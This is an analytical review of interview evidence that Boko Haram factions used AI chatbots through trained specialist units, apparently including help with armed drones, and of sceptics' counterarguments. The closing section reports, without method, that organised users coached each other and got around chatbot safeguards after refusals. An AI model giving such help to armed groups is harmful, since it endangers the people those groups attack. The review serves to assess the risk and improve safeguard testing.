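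The interviews provide their strongest evidence on how the factions organised their use of AI. Many people could have observed a training course, a specialist unit or a rule about who may use a laptop, and rival factions with different trainers reportedly had similar arrangements. Meeting people more than once also gave Juelich chances to notice inconsistencies. However, the 57 interviews do not provide 57 independent accounts, and former members may have compared memories since leaving. Some may also have exaggerated to seem important or to tell a researcher interested in AI what she seemed to want to hear.

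The sample suits a study of how the chatbots were used, because commanders and specialists were the people allowed to use them. It can't show how common chatbot use was across either faction. People who had worked with the AI units might remember AI as central even if the units handled only a small share of the questions that came up.

Memory is a much weaker guide to whether the chatbots improved the results. The interviewees reported stronger explosives, better coordinated attacks and fewer casualties in their own ranks, but nobody measured these changes. The way commanders used chatbots could also have misled them. Suppose half of all operations succeed by chance, and commanders ask a chatbot for advice only after a failure. Half of the next operations will succeed even if the advice is worthless, and those commanders will remember that they asked a chatbot and then succeeded.

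*Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) describes the group's resurgence after a period of relative decline, with more than 300 incidents in 2025 by the time of writing in June and at least 16 military bases overrun. The timing alone can't show whether chatbots contributed, because there are other possible causes. ISS emphasises the factions' spy networks, which gather information before their offensives. The foreign trainers may also have taught other skills during the same visits.

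Attack statistics could also fail to show a real benefit to armed groups from chatbots, because governments use AI too. Bacon says the Somali authorities have installed AI-assisted cameras across Mogadishu that have made it much harder for al-Shabaab to attack there. If a chatbot made a group more capable while cameras made its targets safer, the number of attacks might not change. Bacon also worries about governments using such systems against their political opponents.

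Juelich is careful about most of these limits. She does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, or test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. Some summaries of her study make stronger claims. Small Wars Journal, for example, concludes that groups are "automating operational planning", but the interviewees described people asking a chatbot questions and passing the answers to commanders, who still made the decisions.

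The most direct claim of uplift concerns armed drones. Juelich says former members told her that ISWAP had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help, but mastered the skill only after a chatbot gave it specific answers. This is better evidence than a general impression of improvement, because it describes what the group had tried first. But months of practice and foreign help may have brought the group close to success, and the chatbot may have supplied only the last piece of information. Islamic State had built a drone programme years before chatbots existed, and al-Shabaab learned from people. ISWAP would probably have succeeded eventually, so the chatbot may have helped it succeed sooner, though nobody knows how much sooner.

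### What research on terrorist innovation predicts

The three British researchers base their scepticism on how terrorists choose technology. Existing studies list 19 qualities that attract terrorists to a tool, which the researchers reduce to three: what it can do, how easy it is to get and use, and what effect it has. Chatbots are easy to get and use. The researchers see gains in efficiency but little sign of new capabilities, and they expect attackers to keep choosing cheap, simple and reliable methods.

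They also point to past false alarms. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British and American leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks. The researchers know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers have killed many people with knives and vehicles. The researchers argue that spending time and money on imagined threats leaves less for real ones.

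That history is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on what a technology could do, but it is a weaker objection to Juelich, who reports what people say they did. Writing before her study appeared, the researchers cited Thomas Hegghammer, a terrorism scholar who had observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI and who thought they had no operational need for it. Her interviewees contradict this. The researchers also note that only 13% of people in Chad, which borders the region where Boko Haram fights, had internet access in 2025. That would hold back a movement that wanted every fighter to have a chatbot, but not one that gives access to a few trusted people.

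Broekaert and Clarke draw on a four-phase model of how armed groups adopt technology. Early experiments often go badly. The group then refines its methods while the commercial product improves. This leads to a breakthrough and a sharp rise in effective use. Finally, governments respond and the two sides compete. The model implies that a technology shouldn't be dismissed because its first users are clumsy, and also that a group can use a tool for years before getting much out of it.

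They cite other research suggesting that adoption depends on a group's own capacity to innovate and its links to other groups. Boko Haram fits this well, because the former members described outside trainers and specialist units and said a shortage of skilled people was holding the group back. If that account is right, links between jihadist groups may matter as much as the quality of the chatbots in determining where the practice spreads.

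Broekaert and Clarke's own evidence comes mostly from propaganda and online discussions among Islamic State's supporters. They found people asking chatbots about explosives and suggesting ideas for drones, but no proof that these discussions had led to attacks. In June 2025, the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan called using AI a religious duty, then retracted it. Broekaert and Clarke judged that the magazine's advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

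If the former members are right, trainers had by then been visiting ISWAP's camps for up to two years. The magazine may have been a poor guide to what other branches were doing. Broekaert and Clarke say that innovation often starts with fighters or supporters and reaches official propaganda only later. Juelich's account fits their theory, but suggests that the process had gone further than they could see from their sources.

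### Disagreements about facts and about importance

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This supports the British researchers, but not entirely independently, because CSIS quotes them when it says that worst-case speculation has shaped many claims about AI. It also doesn't put CSIS in conflict with Juelich, since Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, later called her study groundbreaking.

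Juelich herself says that "for now we mostly see compounding efficiency gains". Bacon estimates, as a rough judgement rather than a measurement, that AI improves some activities of some groups by 5% to 10%, perhaps 20%. She is more curious about future groups that build AI into their methods from the start, because established groups already have methods of their own.

Like Juelich, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism thinks analysts have underestimated operational use, but he accepts much of the sceptics' reasoning about efficiency. The table separates questions that better evidence could answer from those that depend on which threshold one chooses.

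| Question | More sceptical view | Juelich and Hadley | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do organised groups use chatbots in operations? | Little evidence beyond propaganda and online talk | Yes, and more than analysts assumed | Fact |
| Have chatbots made groups more effective? | Limited evidence so far | Users report gains, but nobody has measured them | Fact |
| Do gains in efficiency deserve alarm? | Usually not, given other threats | Yes, because small gains add up | Importance |
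| When is a capability new? | When terrorism as a whole changes | When a particular group acquires it | Definition |

The interviews should change opinion a good deal on the first question, because they are the most detailed evidence available about an organised group and sceptics relied on sources that would have missed such use. They should change opinion much less on the second, because they contain no outcomes and no comparison.

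The last row shows why people can read the same interviews and draw opposite conclusions. Armed drones were not new in 2025, so someone looking for a transformation of terrorism would not see one in ISWAP's use of them. For the people ISWAP attacks, it makes no difference that other groups had drones first. Juelich argues that analysts set too high a standard for calling a capability new, and she has a point, since by their standard even a chemical or biological weapon would not be new. But her standard has a weakness too, because armed groups constantly acquire skills that others already have. A capability that is new to one group is evidence of AI's importance only if the group would otherwise have gone without it or waited much longer.

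She also suggests that gradual gains can eventually let a group overcome a problem it had long failed to solve. That is plausible for a group that practises constantly, and the drone account may be an example, but a single remembered case can't show how often this happens.

### Evidence that could settle the factual questions

As with individual planners, AI companies may hold the best evidence. If the AI units used paid accounts on several platforms, as the interviewees said, the companies could have records of the units' questions and the chatbots' answers. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, says of Juelich's interviews, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect." She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such interviews with classified intelligence and company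 data. Matching even a few user accounts to the interviews would show whether the former members remembered accurately, though not whether the chatbots' advice improved an attack.

If researchers could establish when commanders in different areas were trained, they could estimate the effect on attacks by checking whether results changed in each area soon afterwards, compared with areas still waiting for training. The factions chose whom to train and may have chosen their ablest commanders, so researchers would have to compare changes over time, not just which commanders did better. They would also need to account for anything else the trainers taught.

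Similar interviews with former members of other groups would show whether Boko Haram is unusual. Al-Shabaab would be a useful test because Bacon's impression of it is so different. If its former members also described specialist units and regular training, her impression would start to look like an underestimate, similar to the earlier ones of ISWAP. If they described little use, the case for a general change among jihadist groups would be weaker.

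### What follows for safeguards

Companies told Juelich that their safeguards had improved since the period she studied. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse requests for help with weapons and violence. Juelich replies that people can still get around the safeguards on recent models, and cites the GAO's covert tests as a sign that the problem persists. Newer models are also more capable, so getting around their safeguards may help a user more. Nobody can tell from interviews about 2023 to 2025 whether a trained group now gets more useful help or less.

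Most tests of safeguards simulate one person working alone. The former members described people who received coaching, shared what they learned and kept trying after a refusal. Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against organised teams like these, and to meet minimum standards across providers so that the least careful company doesn't undermine the others' safeguards.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies have put far more visible effort into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats than into conventional attacks. Boko Haram carries out conventional attacks, and the only uses of AI that its former members described were for such attacks. In War on the Rocks, the co-founder of Cinder, a company that sells safety services to AI developers, writes that terrorist use is not the most profound risk from AI but deserves more attention than it gets. He acknowledges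 his commercial interest.

The sceptics' concern about wasted resources is a good argument against expensive programmes based on interviews with 27 people, but a much weaker one against adding organised teams to the safety tests that companies already run. Adding them would be worthwhile even if the gains to groups like Boko Haram are at the bottom of Bacon's range.
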